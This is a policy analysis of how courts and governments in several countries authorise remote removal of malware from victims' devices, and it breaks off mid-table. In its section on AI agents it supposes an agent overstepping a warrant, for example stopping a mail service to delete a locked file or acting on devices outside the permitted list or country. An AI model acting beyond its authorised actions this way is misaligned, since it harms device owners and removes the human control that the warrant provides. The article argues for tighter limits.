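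Iftimie defends the operation mostly on practical grounds. The hackers were reckless and worked for a state, many of the remaining victims were small or medium-sized businesses that couldn't defend against them, and the FBI probably had no quick and reliable way to contact everyone. The operation affected only the web shells, and a judge reviewed the plan first. These are good reasons to think the operation was worthwhile, but most of them don't show that Rule 41 permitted it.

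Edgar doubts that the judge's review achieves much. A magistrate judge's job is to decide whether there is probable cause, not to assess whether an operation will work or what might go wrong. In the Exchange case, the FBI assured the judge that the command was safe by describing its own test and its briefing of an expert. Edgar wants courts to be able to get independent technical advice.

The seizure theory fits best when the FBI copies a file and deletes it. It is harder to apply when the FBI changes a firewall rule or resets a router's settings, as it did in later operations, because these changes don't obviously take anything away. In the KV botnet affidavit, the FBI asked for permission to take "limited, reversible steps" in addition to removing the malware. A patch would be even harder to call a seizure, because it adds software to the device.

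### One warrant for hundreds of strangers

The other main objection is that a single warrant for hundreds of people's computers can't be particular enough. The Fourth Amendment was written to prevent general warrants, which had let colonial officials search more or less where they liked. Edgar worries that a nationwide hacking warrant comes close to reviving them. Some critics went further and argued that a warrant must give the physical location of each computer. The Federalist Society's *Amendments to Federal Criminal Rule 41 Address Venue Not Hacking Powers* sets out this objection while defending the Rule 41 amendment. The Justice Department answers that a warrant may cover many places if officers justify searching each one.

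In the Exchange case, the department's argument is stronger than Schwarz's. Attachment A of the warrant gave the exact address of each file, which is more precise than a street address that leaves officers to search a whole house. Schwarz objected that the warrant didn't identify the victims or the places to be searched, but the public copy is redacted.

The KV botnet warrants were looser because, as Edgar describes them, they applied to any router in the United States that carried the malware. Neither the judge nor the government knew where all the routers were or who owned them. The government argues that the warrants were still particular because they identified the malicious code and the kind of device. That may be specific enough if the FBI has a reliable test for the infection. But a judge who approves a description instead of a list doesn't know which devices the FBI will enter, and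 has to trust the FBI to apply the description correctly.

### How clean-up became routine

Iftimie thought the Exchange operation was the first in which the Justice Department had used criminal law to enter victims' systems on a large scale and remove malware. In February 2021 the FBI had applied under the same provision to search computers infected with Emotet, another botnet, but foreign police carried out the steps that reached victims' computers.

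In 2022 the FBI used Rule 41 against Cyclops Blink, a botnet that Russian military hackers had built from firewall devices made by WatchGuard. CyberScoop's *DOJ’s Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go* (2022) reports that the FBI had physical access to some of the infected devices. The FBI studied these and worked out how to reach all the devices that controlled the botnet, then removed the malware without the owners' permission. The warrant did not allow agents to view or retrieve the owners' data.

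The lawyers CyberScoop interviewed disagreed about the operation. Scott Shackelford, a law professor, said that courts were becoming "de facto cybersecurity regulators" and that the FBI could now hack computers at will without a specific warrant. The second claim is overstated, because the FBI had a warrant for the operation and CyberScoop knew of no case in which it had used the amended rule without one.

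Shoba Pillay, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thought the warrant resolved the privacy concern. She was more troubled by the idea of the government deleting things from private computers without telling the owners, and asked whether it could be confident about the effect on each machine. That is an engineering question, which a judge doesn't settle by finding probable cause.

Pillay also found an analogy by April Falcon Doss helpful. If someone had planted bombs on private property across several states, the FBI would enter and defuse them, especially if the owners couldn't easily find them. That is a fair argument for entering without consent, but police don't wait weeks to deal with an armed bomb. More than five weeks passed between Microsoft's warning about Exchange and the first day on which the FBI asked to enter the servers. An emergency that lasts that long leaves time for a judge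 to ask about testing and side effects.

In 2023 the FBI applied for warrants under Rule 41 to act against Snake, a Russian spying tool described in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (Forry, 2023), and against the criminal botnet Qakbot. By then the paperwork had become standard, and the Qakbot papers (Justice Department, 2023) contain almost the same sentence as the Emotet and Exchange papers, ruling out any change to how the infected computers function. The router operations of 2024 and 2026 followed.

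In November 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites, and seized the American domain names that its operators used. The court unsealed the warrants that week. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organisation, worked with internet providers and national response teams to find infected systems and help warn their owners. Lawyers had argued in 2021 about whether the FBI could delete malware from strangers' servers at all, but the department now presented deletion as one part of a larger operation that included seizures and warnings.

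No appellate court appears to have ruled on whether Rule 41 permits remote clean-up. In 2016 the Justice Department reassured critics that people could challenge these warrants afterward, for example if prosecutors used the evidence at a trial. Courts examined the Playpen warrant this way. But a clean-up seldom leads to a trial, because the hackers are usually abroad, and few owners will go to court over the removal of an unwanted program. The practice therefore rests on the decisions of individual magistrate judges, who heard only from the government.

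### What a warrant for an AI agent would have to name

The judge in the Exchange case had the address of every web shell, an example of the command that would delete it, and the FBI's statement that the command had passed a test. If an AI agent did the work, officials could still give the judge the addresses but not the commands.

Government lawyers could argue that a warrant needn't specify the commands an agent will run, just as a warrant for a house needn't specify which door officers will use. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a warrant needn't specify exactly how officers will carry it out, though a court can later review whether they acted reasonably.

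The Court has been stricter about what officers may take. In *Marron v. United States* (1927), it said that the warrant should leave nothing about this to their discretion. If an AI agent finds an unfamiliar program, decides that it is malicious and deletes it, the agent has chosen both what to seize and how to seize it. The later review that the Court assumed in *Dalia* rarely happens after a clean-up.

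If the FBI had told an AI agent to remove the Exchange web shells, the agent might have found one it couldn't delete because another program was using the file. A fixed command would have failed and left the web shell in place. The agent might have shut down the email service, deleted the file and restarted the service. If the restart had failed, a business would have lost its email. Even if the restart had worked, the agent would probably have broken the warrant's ban on altering how the server functioned.

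A warrant for an agent would therefore need more detail than the Exchange warrant. It would have to include an action list, which is a closed list of the operations the agent is technically able to perform on a device. The table compares what the FBI gave the judge in 2021 with what a judge would need for an agent.

| Item | Exchange operation | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Servers at the listed web shell addresses | A list that officials complete in advance and the agent can't extend |
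| What to remove | The web shell at each address | Files that match a stated location or digital fingerprint, not whatever the agent considers malicious |
| What to read | The web shell | The folders, settings and program lists that the agent needs to find the malware |
| Actions | Copy the file, then delete it with a tested command | An action list, with the conditions for using each operation |
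| Forbidden effects | Copying other content or altering how the server works | The same, with examples such as stopping a service or changing a password |
| End point | Fourteen days | A time limit, and the events that require the agent to stop sooner |

The list of devices matters because Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers only computers that someone has already damaged. If an agent moves from an infected router to a clean laptop on the same network, it goes beyond both the warrant and the rule, even if there is a sensible reason to check the laptop.

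Permission to read is likely to cause the most difficulty. In the Exchange operation, the FBI knew where each web shell was, so it didn't need to look through the server. An agent that has to find the malware must look at other things first, which is a search. Iftimie, who supported that operation, said people would rightly be concerned if the FBI went onto victims' computers indiscriminately to see what was there. An agent also sends what it reads to the AI model that chooses its next step. That model will usually be running on another computer, so reading a file may mean copying it. The warrant would have to specify where the data may go, who may see it and when the FBI must delete it.

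If an agent needs an operation that isn't on its list, it should stop and leave the device as it is. Officials can then ask the judge to amend the warrant. The FBI needed only about four of its fourteen days to clean the Exchange servers, so it would have had time to go back to court about the ones where the command failed.

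## Who gives permission in other countries

In the United States, a magistrate judge must approve a clean-up. In other countries, approval may come from a minister, a senior police officer or a commission that parliament created for the purpose. Most of these systems have some form of independent authorisation, meaning approval by a judge, commissioner or commission outside the agency that wants to act. The laws also differ in what can be approved, as some let an agency repair a privately owned computer while others only let it look inside.

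### The Netherlands

Dutch police acted on victims' computers in the Bredolab case of 2010, but they had no explicit hacking power until the Computer Crime Act III took effect in March 2019. A public prosecutor must get written authorisation from an investigating judge before the police secretly enter a device. The suspected offence must be serious and the investigation must urgently require the entry. An order lasts up to four weeks, and the judge can renew it.

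Once inside, police may identify the device or its user, intercept communications, copy stored data or make data inaccessible. They may generally copy data or make it inaccessible only if the offence carries at least eight years in prison or appears on a government list. Making data inaccessible can mean keeping a copy for the case and removing the original, which is very close to what the FBI did with the Exchange web shells.

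The Act covers devices that the suspect uses, whoever owns them. A prosecutor could argue that a hacker who sends commands through someone else's router is using it. That reading seems sensible for a botnet, but it stretches a power that lawmakers wrote mainly for suspects' own phones and servers.

The Dutch justice inspectorate reviews how police use the power. In its annual reports, it has repeatedly found that police often use commercial software that a testing service hasn't approved, although they are normally supposed to use approved tools. Because suppliers kept the software's workings secret, nobody in government could fully check it, even though a judge had approved the entry. The inspectorate couldn't establish exactly what the software did on a device or rule out that the supplier had access.

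### Germany

German law starts from the device owner's rights. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence service secretly search computers over the internet. The court relied on a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, which it derived from the constitution's protection of personality. Confidentiality covers what is on the device, and integrity covers control over it. An outsider who becomes able to use the device's functions and storage therefore interferes with the right even without reading any files.

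The right applies to systems that can hold enough personal data to reveal a good deal about someone's life. A laptop or phone clearly qualifies, a web camera might not, and a home router is somewhere in between. The court allowed secret entry only when facts point to a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as a person's life or liberty or the foundations of the state. In principle, a judge must approve the entry first. A botnet about to shut down hospitals could meet that standard, but one that knocks gaming websites offline probably couldn't.

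Since 2017, Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure has let police use spyware in two ways. They can intercept messages on the device itself, which gets around encryption, or carry out an "online search" of everything stored there. A panel of regional court judges must approve an online search, for at most a month at a time. In an emergency the presiding judge can act alone, but the order lapses unless the panel confirms it within three working days. According to official statistics, police carry out a handful of online searches a year.

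Police may search a third party's device if facts suggest that the suspect uses it and that searching the suspect's own devices won't be enough. They may make only the changes they need to collect data, and must undo them afterwards as far as technically possible. The requirement to undo changes suits a search, but police want the changes they make in a clean-up to last.

The Constitutional Court issued two decisions on these powers in June 2025. One narrowed them by striking down the use of spyware to intercept messages when the suspected offence carries a maximum of three years or less. The same decision found a formal defect in the online search provision, because parliament hadn't named the right to telecommunications secrecy among the rights it was restricting, but left the provision in force until parliament corrects it. The other decision rejected a challenge to North Rhine-Westphalia's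 police law.

Germany's closest equivalent to a clean-up power is a 2021 law that lets the Federal Office for Information Security order an internet provider with more than 100,000 customers to send clean-up commands to infected systems. The danger must be significant, the order must name the malware, and the provider must be technically able to comply. The office has to involve the telecoms regulator and the data protection commissioner, but it doesn't need a judge's approval.

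German politicians have argued for years about giving a federal agency its own power to disrupt attacks. The coalition that took office in 2021 rejected "hackbacks" in principle. Its successor agreed in 2025 to expand active cyber defence within constitutional limits. The constitution leaves averting danger mostly to the sixteen states, so a general federal power might require a constitutional amendment. A federal agency that wanted to enter a router would need authority from an enacted law, not just a coalition agreement.

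### Canada's router warrant

On 1 May 2024, Justice Catherine Kane of Canada's Federal Court approved the kind of operation that German criminal procedure leaves little room for. She gave the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the country's domestic spy agency, a warrant to act against two botnets that foreign adversaries controlled. The Hacker News (2026) describes the targets as servers, small-office and home routers, and household devices such as doorbells, cameras and televisions, all in Canada. The warrant allowed CSIS to alter, degrade and destroy botnet data on these devices and disconnect them from the botnets. Schmitz (2026), in *Federal Court discloses first decision on cyber ‘threat reduction measures’*, calls the warrant the first of its kind.

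Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985) lets the service reduce threats as well as collect intelligence on them. Parliament added the power to reduce threats in 2015 and revised it in 2019. To use it, the service must have reasonable grounds to believe that an activity threatens Canada's security. Its response must be reasonable and proportional, given the other means available and the foreseeable effects on third parties, including their privacy. The service must also consult other federal agencies, as appropriate, about whether they could deal with the threat.

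CSIS needs a warrant whenever its measures would otherwise break Canadian law or limit a constitutional right. Wiping data from someone's router would ordinarily be the crime of computer mischief, so CSIS needed a warrant to do it. Under the 2019 text of the *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act*, a minister approves the application, and then an official swears an affidavit describing the threat, the proposed measures and their likely effects on third parties. If a judge agrees, the warrant must specify the measures and may include any conditions the judge thinks advisable in the public interest.

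These warrants last at most 60 or 120 days, depending on the type of threat, and the section governing them has no emergency procedure. According to CKPGToday's *Canada’s spy service received judge’s OK to target malware-infected devices* (2026), the court gave CSIS 120 days and later renewed the warrant for another 120. An official had told the judge that the botnets posed "imminent risks" and that CSIS would remove the compromised devices "as soon as possible". The two periods add up to about eight months, which is a long time to deal with an imminent risk. There may be a good explanation, such as devices becoming infected again, but the press accounts don't give one.

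*Canada's Spy Service Won Permission to Hack Two State-Linked Botnets* (The Bureau, 2026) reports that a security-cleared lawyer took part in the hearing to probe the government's evidence. American clean-up warrants usually lack this safeguard. The lawyer won a requirement that CSIS use the least intrusive means available. CSIS also promised not to try to identify users or intercept content, and to destroy any personal information it collected by accident. The lawyer's role still falls short of the independent technical advice that Edgar wanted, because a lawyer can't necessarily tell whether a command will break a device such as a doorbell.

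The weakest part of the case is how CSIS found the devices. It had collected their internet addresses without a warrant, and in early 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada had held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those addresses. According to The Bureau, the Federal Court found in a separate classified decision that the collection was lawful because it wasn't intrusive and led only to devices, not people. That distinction is hard to apply to a home, because a doorbell's address leads to a particular owner's device even though it may not reveal the owner's name.

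The court finished its reasons in February 2026 and released a redacted version on 15 June, more than two years after the judge first granted the warrant. CSIS must notify Canada's national security review agency after it takes such measures. The provisions that create the power don't require CSIS to tell the owners, and The Hacker News couldn't determine whether anyone had told them.

### The United Kingdom

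British law treats hacking a device to obtain information separately from hacking it to make repairs. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an "equipment interference" warrant lets an agency hack a device to obtain communications or other information. A Secretary of State issues these warrants for the intelligence agencies, and a chief constable or equivalent officer issues them for the police. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision, an arrangement known as the "double lock".

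The warrant must be necessary for a purpose listed in the Act, such as national security or preventing serious crime, and proportionate to that purpose. It lasts six months and can be renewed. In an urgent case the agency may begin before a commissioner approves the warrant, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends. The commissioner's office publishes annual totals.

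Because an agency that only wants to delete malware isn't trying to obtain information, it would probably have to use an older law about interfering with property. For the intelligence agencies, that law is the Intelligence Services Act 1994. It lets a Secretary of State issue a warrant without a commissioner's approval, so British intelligence agencies may face a weaker check before changing someone's router than before reading data from it.

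The High Court limited the older power in January 2021. Privacy International, a campaign group, had challenged the government's view that one warrant under the 1994 Act could cover a broad class of property. A specialist tribunal had agreed with the government, but the High Court did not, relying on English judges' hostility to general warrants since the eighteenth century. It held that a warrant must itself be specific enough to show officers which property they may interfere with, and can't leave that choice to them.

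If a Secretary of State signed a warrant for "every router in Britain that runs this malware" and attached a digital fingerprint of the program, the warrant might survive a legal challenge, because an officer could check the fingerprint without much judgement. A warrant for "every router that a hostile state may be using" almost certainly wouldn't, because the officer would be deciding which routers the warrant covered.

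The ruling has less effect on the 2016 Act, in which Parliament expressly allowed warrants to cover equipment used for a particular activity. Those warrants still need a commissioner's approval.

### Japan

Of these countries, Japan has written the most direct clean-up power into law. Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* that the FBI's clean-up of the KV botnet helped build support for it. Japan also had its own incidents to consider, including a ransomware attack on the port of Nagoya in 2023.

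Japan's parliament passed two laws on 16 May 2025 after amending the government's bills, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) that the cabinet had decided to begin active cyber defense operations on 1 October 2026. They began that day, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026).

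The bill that the government sent to parliament, the Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, allows police to act on any computer that sends or receives harmful traffic or stores the malicious data. This includes an infected family router as well as a criminal's server, although news coverage mostly describes police entering attackers' servers. The details below also come from the bill, so particular clauses may differ in the law as passed.

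Only police officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency may use the power, and they must have the necessary knowledge and ability. A designated officer must find communications or data that someone is using, or appears to be using, for a cyberattack or similar wrongdoing. There must also be an urgent need to act because serious harm to life, health or property could otherwise follow. This threshold is wider than Germany's because serious harm to property is enough.

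The officer can then order the computer's administrator to delete the malicious data or take other steps normally needed to prevent the harm. The officer can instead connect to the computer and do this directly. The bill doesn't require the officer to try the order first, though many owners might act if asked. The officer may also inspect records about how the computer operates, but only as far as the job normally requires, and mustn't needlessly disrupt anyone's legitimate business.

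Before acting, the officer needs approval from a new independent body, the Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission. The officer can act without approval if there is no time to ask for it. The bill's example is a computer that is already sending traffic that seriously disrupts an important system, or threatens to. The officer must then promptly report to the commission, which checks whether the action was proper and can recommend changes to the police chief. Because this review comes afterward, the officer may already have deleted something that a recommendation can't restore.

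The commission checks each request against the conditions in the law, which already include an "urgent need", so every request will be urgent in some sense. The exception will stay narrow only if the commission insists on distinguishing harm that needs a fast response from harm that can't wait for a telephone call.

The prime minister can also send in the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, if someone outside Japan has carried out a highly organised and planned attack on an important computer and there is a strong risk of serious damage to national security. The military's special skills or information must also be indispensable, and the commission that supervises the police must request or agree to its involvement. Military personnel work jointly with the police and need the same prior approval, with the same exception for urgent cases. The prime minister sets the length of a military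 operation and must end it early if it is no longer needed. The article sets no time limit for police operations.

Afterwards the officer must tell the computer's administrator without delay, unless this would hinder efforts to prevent harm or the administrator can't be found. Jxck notes, however, that the government doesn't announce these measures, so there may never be a public list of uses. In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a study from the defence ministry's research institute, Yamaguchi (山口, 2025) recommends disclosing some information so that Japan can defend the legitimacy of its actions to other countries. The same information would help Japanese owners judge what the commission is approving.

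The scheme's new government powers over communications data do not start until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). These powers are meant to help the government find malicious servers, so for more than a year police can enter computers without the main new tool for finding them. The powers worry critics because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications.

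### Australia

Australia has separate laws for disrupting crime and for rescuing essential services. The first, the Identify and Disrupt Act of 2021, created a "data disruption warrant" for the federal police and the national criminal intelligence agency. The warrant lets officers add, copy, delete or alter data on a computer to frustrate a crime, usually one that carries at least three years in prison. A judge or an authorised tribunal member issues the warrant if disruption is likely to help substantially and is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

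The warrant lasts up to 90 days and can be extended. When there is an imminent risk of serious violence to a person or substantial damage to property, a senior officer can authorise disruption and seek approval within 48 hours. The Act also restricts damage to people who are using a computer lawfully, which would give the owner of an infected router some protection. An official review of Australia's intelligence laws had recommended against giving police specific disruption powers, but the government went ahead.

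Parliament set the power to issue these warrants to expire in September 2026, five years after it began. Anyone asked to approve or challenge a later warrant should first find the law that extended the power.

The second law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, is for emergencies at places such as power companies, hospitals and banks. It lets the home affairs minister authorise officials to ask Australia's signals intelligence agency to intervene in a company's systems. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. The minister can give this authorisation only if a cyber incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security, no other regulatory system can offer an effective response, and the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself.

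The government calls this power a last resort, and the conditions on its use support that description. The minister must consult the company unless the delay would frustrate the intervention, and an authorisation lasts no more than 20 days. But no judge or other independent body approves it beforehand. The power also wouldn't help much against a botnet, because it protects a particular piece of infrastructure and doesn't give officials access to the thousands of household cameras being used to attack it.

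### Canada's signals intelligence agency

Canada's counterpart to the Australian agency is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). It couldn't have cleaned the Canadian routers under its own powers to disrupt attackers. The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) forbids it to direct operations under those powers at Canadians anywhere, or at any part of the global information infrastructure in Canada. It can give CSIS technical help, and when it does, it has the same authority as CSIS and must keep to the same warrant.

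In Canada, the defence minister authorises the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) to carry out operations abroad. The foreign minister must request or agree to "active" operations, which disrupt foreign threats, but need only be consulted on "defensive" ones, which protect important Canadian systems. The defence minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an operation is proportionate and that its aim couldn't reasonably be achieved by other means. An authorisation lasts up to a year and may allow CSE to modify, disrupt or delete almost anything, so long as it doesn't cause death or injury or interfere with justice or democracy.

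CSE describes this as a "two-key" system in its *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Ministers hold both keys, so the authorisation isn't independent. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner must approve authorisations for CSE's foreign intelligence and cybersecurity work, but those for cyber operations don't go to the commissioner. Of 13 ministerial authorisations in the year to March 2026, nine went through the commissioner and four were for foreign cyber operations.

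One authorisation can cover whole classes of activity, so the total of four doesn't show how many operations CSE carried out or how many computers it entered. In one operation, the agency disabled a ransomware group's infrastructure and deleted a large amount of stolen data that the group was advertising for sale.

The Act treats private networks in Canada differently. CSE can help protect a private system that the government has designated as important, but the application must include a written request from the system's owner or operator.

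### The systems side by side

The table shows the main power in each country. "Annual totals" means that an official body publishes yearly figures.

| Power | Who approves | Main threshold | Permitted actions | Time limit | Urgent route | Published uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, hacking order | Investigating judge, on a prosecutor's application | Serious offence and urgent investigative need | Search, intercept, copy, make data inaccessible | Four weeks, renewable | Judge must still authorise | Annual inspectorate reports |
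| Germany, online search | Panel of judges | Particularly serious offence | Copy data, with only the changes this requires | One month, renewable | Presiding judge; panel confirms in three working days | Annual totals |
| UK, equipment interference | Minister or police chief, then Judicial Commissioner | Listed purpose; necessary and proportionate | Obtain information | Six months, renewable | Commissioner decides within three working days | Annual totals |
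| Japan, police neutralisation | Independent commission | Urgent need to prevent serious harm | Delete malicious data, inspect operating records, take other normal preventive steps | None in the article | Act first, then report promptly | Government doesn't announce them |
| Australia, data disruption | Judge or tribunal member | Disruption likely to frustrate an offence | Add, copy, delete or alter data | 90 days, extendable | Senior officer; approval sought within 48 hours | Annual totals |
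| Australia, critical infrastructure | Home affairs minister, with two others agreeing | Serious national risk; company unable or unwilling to act | Intervene in the company's systems | 20 days | Minister may skip consulting the company | Annual totals |
| Canada, CSIS warrant | Minister, then judge | Threat to national security; proportionate response | Alter, remove, disrupt or destroy, as the warrant specifies | 60 or 120 days | None in the section on warrants | One known botnet warrant, renewed once |
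| Canada, CSE cyber operations | Defence minister; foreign minister agrees or is consulted | Proportionate; no other reasonable means | Disrupt, modify or delete, outside Canada | One year | Foreign minister may first agree orally | Four authorisations in 2025–26 |

Of the powers in the table, the Japanese power and the Canadian warrant are best suited to cleaning up victims' devices. Both expressly allow officials to remove things, and both require approval from outside the agency first, except in urgent cases in Japan. The Canadian warrant has stricter time limits, while the Japanese power has better rules for telling owners.

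### Could software make the decision?

Each of these laws requires approval from a judge, a minister, a senior officer or a commission, and none lets software give it. An agency could use AI to help draft an application, but a person with legal authority would still have to decide on it.

It is harder to say whether an AI agent could choose the devices or the actions after approval, because none of these powers was written with such agents in mind. Japan's wording is the most restrictive. A designated police officer must identify the malicious data, recognise the urgent need and act under a police chief's command. An AI agent can't be a police officer, but it could probably carry out a deletion that the officer had chosen. An officer who told it to find and neutralise whatever looked dangerous would be handing over a judgement that the law requires the officer to make.

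That restriction has already been challenged. On 27 October 2026, less than four weeks after the system started, opposition party leader Yuichiro Tamaki said that it might already be obsolete. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026), Tamaki argued that attackers can use AI without restrictions while defenders can't, and proposed changing the law to create an "Active Cyber Defense 2.0". His worry about speed is fair, but it doesn't show that the officer's judgement is what slows operations down. Nobody outside the government can check whether it does, because no record of operations has been published.

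A Canadian judge could allow the use of an AI agent under a CSIS warrant. The warrant authorises people to take specified measures, and nothing in the section governing it forbids them to use software that chooses among them. But the warrant can also authorise "any other thing that is reasonably necessary" to carry out those measures. For a human team, that phrase covers small practicalities, but an agent might interpret it far more broadly, so the judge should make a list of permitted actions a condition of the warrant. An Australian judge issuing a data disruption warrant would face much the same problem.

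In Britain, the general warrants ruling would be the obstacle to an operation under the 1994 Act. If officers can't use their own discretion to decide which property a warrant covers, it would be strange to let their software do so. An agent that checked devices against a fixed list or fingerprint would be much less likely to conflict with the ruling.

Dutch rules say police are supposed to have their tools tested beforehand, which is a practical barrier to using AI agents. Testers can try an agent on a hundred routers and still not know what it will do on the next one, and their results may no longer apply if the developer updates the model. Germany's provider orders are simpler to judge because they cover clean-up commands for named malware. That wording fits a fixed command fairly well and leaves an agent little room to decide what counts as malicious.

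The Netherlands and Germany must also follow the European Union's directive on police data. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Cutting off a family's internet connection could well count as a decision about a person, though deleting one malicious file might not.

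CSE could most easily use an agent under its existing powers, because its authorisations can cover classes of activity and no outside body has to approve them. The main difficulty would be location. If an agent followed a botnet's traffic from an overseas server to a router in Toronto and began deleting files there, CSE would be breaking the law, which forbids such operations on infrastructure in Canada.

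## Acting on computers in another country

The 2016 amendment to Rule 41 let magistrate judges authorise searches across the United States, but their warrants give the FBI no legal authority in other countries. A botnet may have devices in more than a hundred countries, and police often don't know where a device is until it contacts a server they control. Even then, they have to estimate its location from its internet address.

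International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make laws about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there, as does GCSP's *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, protects foreign computers whose use affects American commerce. A criminal who infects a computer in Lima may therefore break American law, but under the traditional rule the FBI needs Peru's permission to search the computer.

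Command servers are easier to deal with, because there are few of them and each usually has a hosting company in a known country. In June 2024 American authorities told France that some of the servers behind SocksEscort, a service that disguised criminals' traffic, were hosted in France. According to the Paris prosecution office (Parquet de Paris, 2026), French, American and Dutch authorities acted together against the service in March 2026, with five other countries involved. Getting every government's agreement is much harder when the targets are hundreds of thousands of victims' computers.

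### Retadup: France acts without asking

Retadup was a worm, malware that copies itself from one computer to another. Its operators used it mainly to generate cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Avast, a Czech antivirus company, found a design flaw that would let whoever controlled the command server remove the worm. Most of the servers were in France, so in March 2019 Avast contacted the gendarmerie, one of the country's two national police forces.

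General Watin-Augouard, a retired inspector general of the gendarmerie, described the operation for InCyber. Infected computers checked a server near Paris for orders every 30 seconds. The gendarmes copied this server and redirected the traffic to their copy. The FBI helped because some of the domain names were American. The copy answered each request with an empty order, which cancelled earlier orders and released the computer from the botnet. According to Avast, the replies made the malware destroy itself.

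Avast counted 850,000 infections by the worm, mostly in Latin America, while Watin-Augouard put the total at more than 1.26 million. SecurityWeek reported that over 85% of the owners had no third-party security software, so few were likely to have removed the worm themselves. According to *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty* (Kenny, 2021), the computers were in 140 states, and France apparently acted without the consent of any of them. Watin-Augouard wrote that none of these states had complained.

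Watin-Augouard argued that France had acted in good faith and harmed nobody, and that the botnet would still have been running if France had sought each state's cooperation. He also argued that the gendarmes did nothing inside the victims' computers, because the computers always contacted the server first. This last argument is weak because the malware made contact without the owner's knowledge, and a reply that disables a program on a computer in Lima takes effect there, whoever opened the connection. Aude Géry, a researcher in public law, had already questioned in the newspaper *Libération* whether the gendarmes could act outside France.

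### Qakbot: a warrant for part of a botnet

Qakbot's operators sold ransomware gangs access to infected computers. In August 2023 the FBI took over the botnet and used it to distribute an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, including more than 200,000 in the United States. The FBI identified that many computers but may have cleaned far fewer.

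Some of the infected computers relayed communications between the others and the operators. According to the Justice Department's warrant application, the FBI planned to contact each relay and replace part of its malware with a module containing a new encryption key, which would lock the operators out. The relays would then connect the other infected computers to an FBI server, which would send them a command to download the uninstaller. The FBI had tested the module and the uninstaller, and its server would collect addresses but no content.

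The warrant covered only computers in the United States, but the FBI told the judge in the same application that victims' computers "throughout the world" would download its file. The application cites no legal authority for acting on the foreign computers. The FBI believed some of the relays were in the United States, so others were presumably abroad. Watin-Augouard's argument about who made contact first wouldn't justify acting on those relays, because an FBI computer contacted them first.

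Authorities in France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took part, which suggests they accepted the clean-up of computers in their own countries. The American announcement doesn't mention consent from any other state. No government appears to have objected publicly.

### PlugX: each state decides

PlugX is malware used for spying, and one version spread on USB sticks. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for an abandoned internet address that this version still contacted for commands. Over the next six months, requests came from about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses active each day. One computer can use many addresses over time, so the daily figure is a better measure of how many computers were infected.

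*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) described two ways Sekoia could clean the computers. A single reply from the server could trigger the malware's built-in command to delete itself, but USB sticks would stay infected. Sekoia could instead send a new program that also cleaned any stick plugged in at the time. This method would take six replies and rearrange the files on the stick, and Aimé and Meslay called it "very intrusive".

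Sekoia left the decision to national authorities and built a website where each government could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign mainly used the self-delete command. Of the governments Sekoia heard from, 34 asked for records of infected addresses in their countries, 22 were interested in a clean-up and ten went ahead. Paris prosecutors supervised the clean-up, which began on 18 July 2024 and eventually reached 5,539 addresses.

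The United States added its own legal step by requiring warrants to delete PlugX from American computers. The FBI worked with French police, who controlled the server, to ask each infected computer for its address, then send the self-delete command only to American ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. An FBI agent counted at least 45,000 American addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023, according to the department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. The difference between the two figures doesn't show how many infected computers the FBI missed, because addresses change and some owners may have removed the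 malware themselves.

The PlugX clean-up is the best legal model among these operations because governments agreed to it in their own territory. The owners hadn't consented, but in the United States a judge had approved the action and internet providers were to notify customers. However, most infections were in countries that didn't take part. Sekoia wrote in an updated report of December 2024, quoted by The Hacker News (2024), that the countries requesting a clean-up "were not the most infected ones".

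### Is sovereignty a rule or a principle?

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. Governments agree that it matters online but disagree about whether it is a binding rule that a cyber operation can break without breaking any other. Some think it is only a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on coercing another state. *Mapping the Position* counts 27 states that have published their own views on sovereignty in cyberspace, and a joint statement by the 55 members of the African Union.

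The Canadian and French positions below come from NATO's cyber defence research centre, the CCDCOE, which publishes the French one as *National position of France (2019)*. Kenny discusses the German, Dutch and British positions, and the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces Israel's.

| Government | Position | A harmless clean-up without the state's consent |
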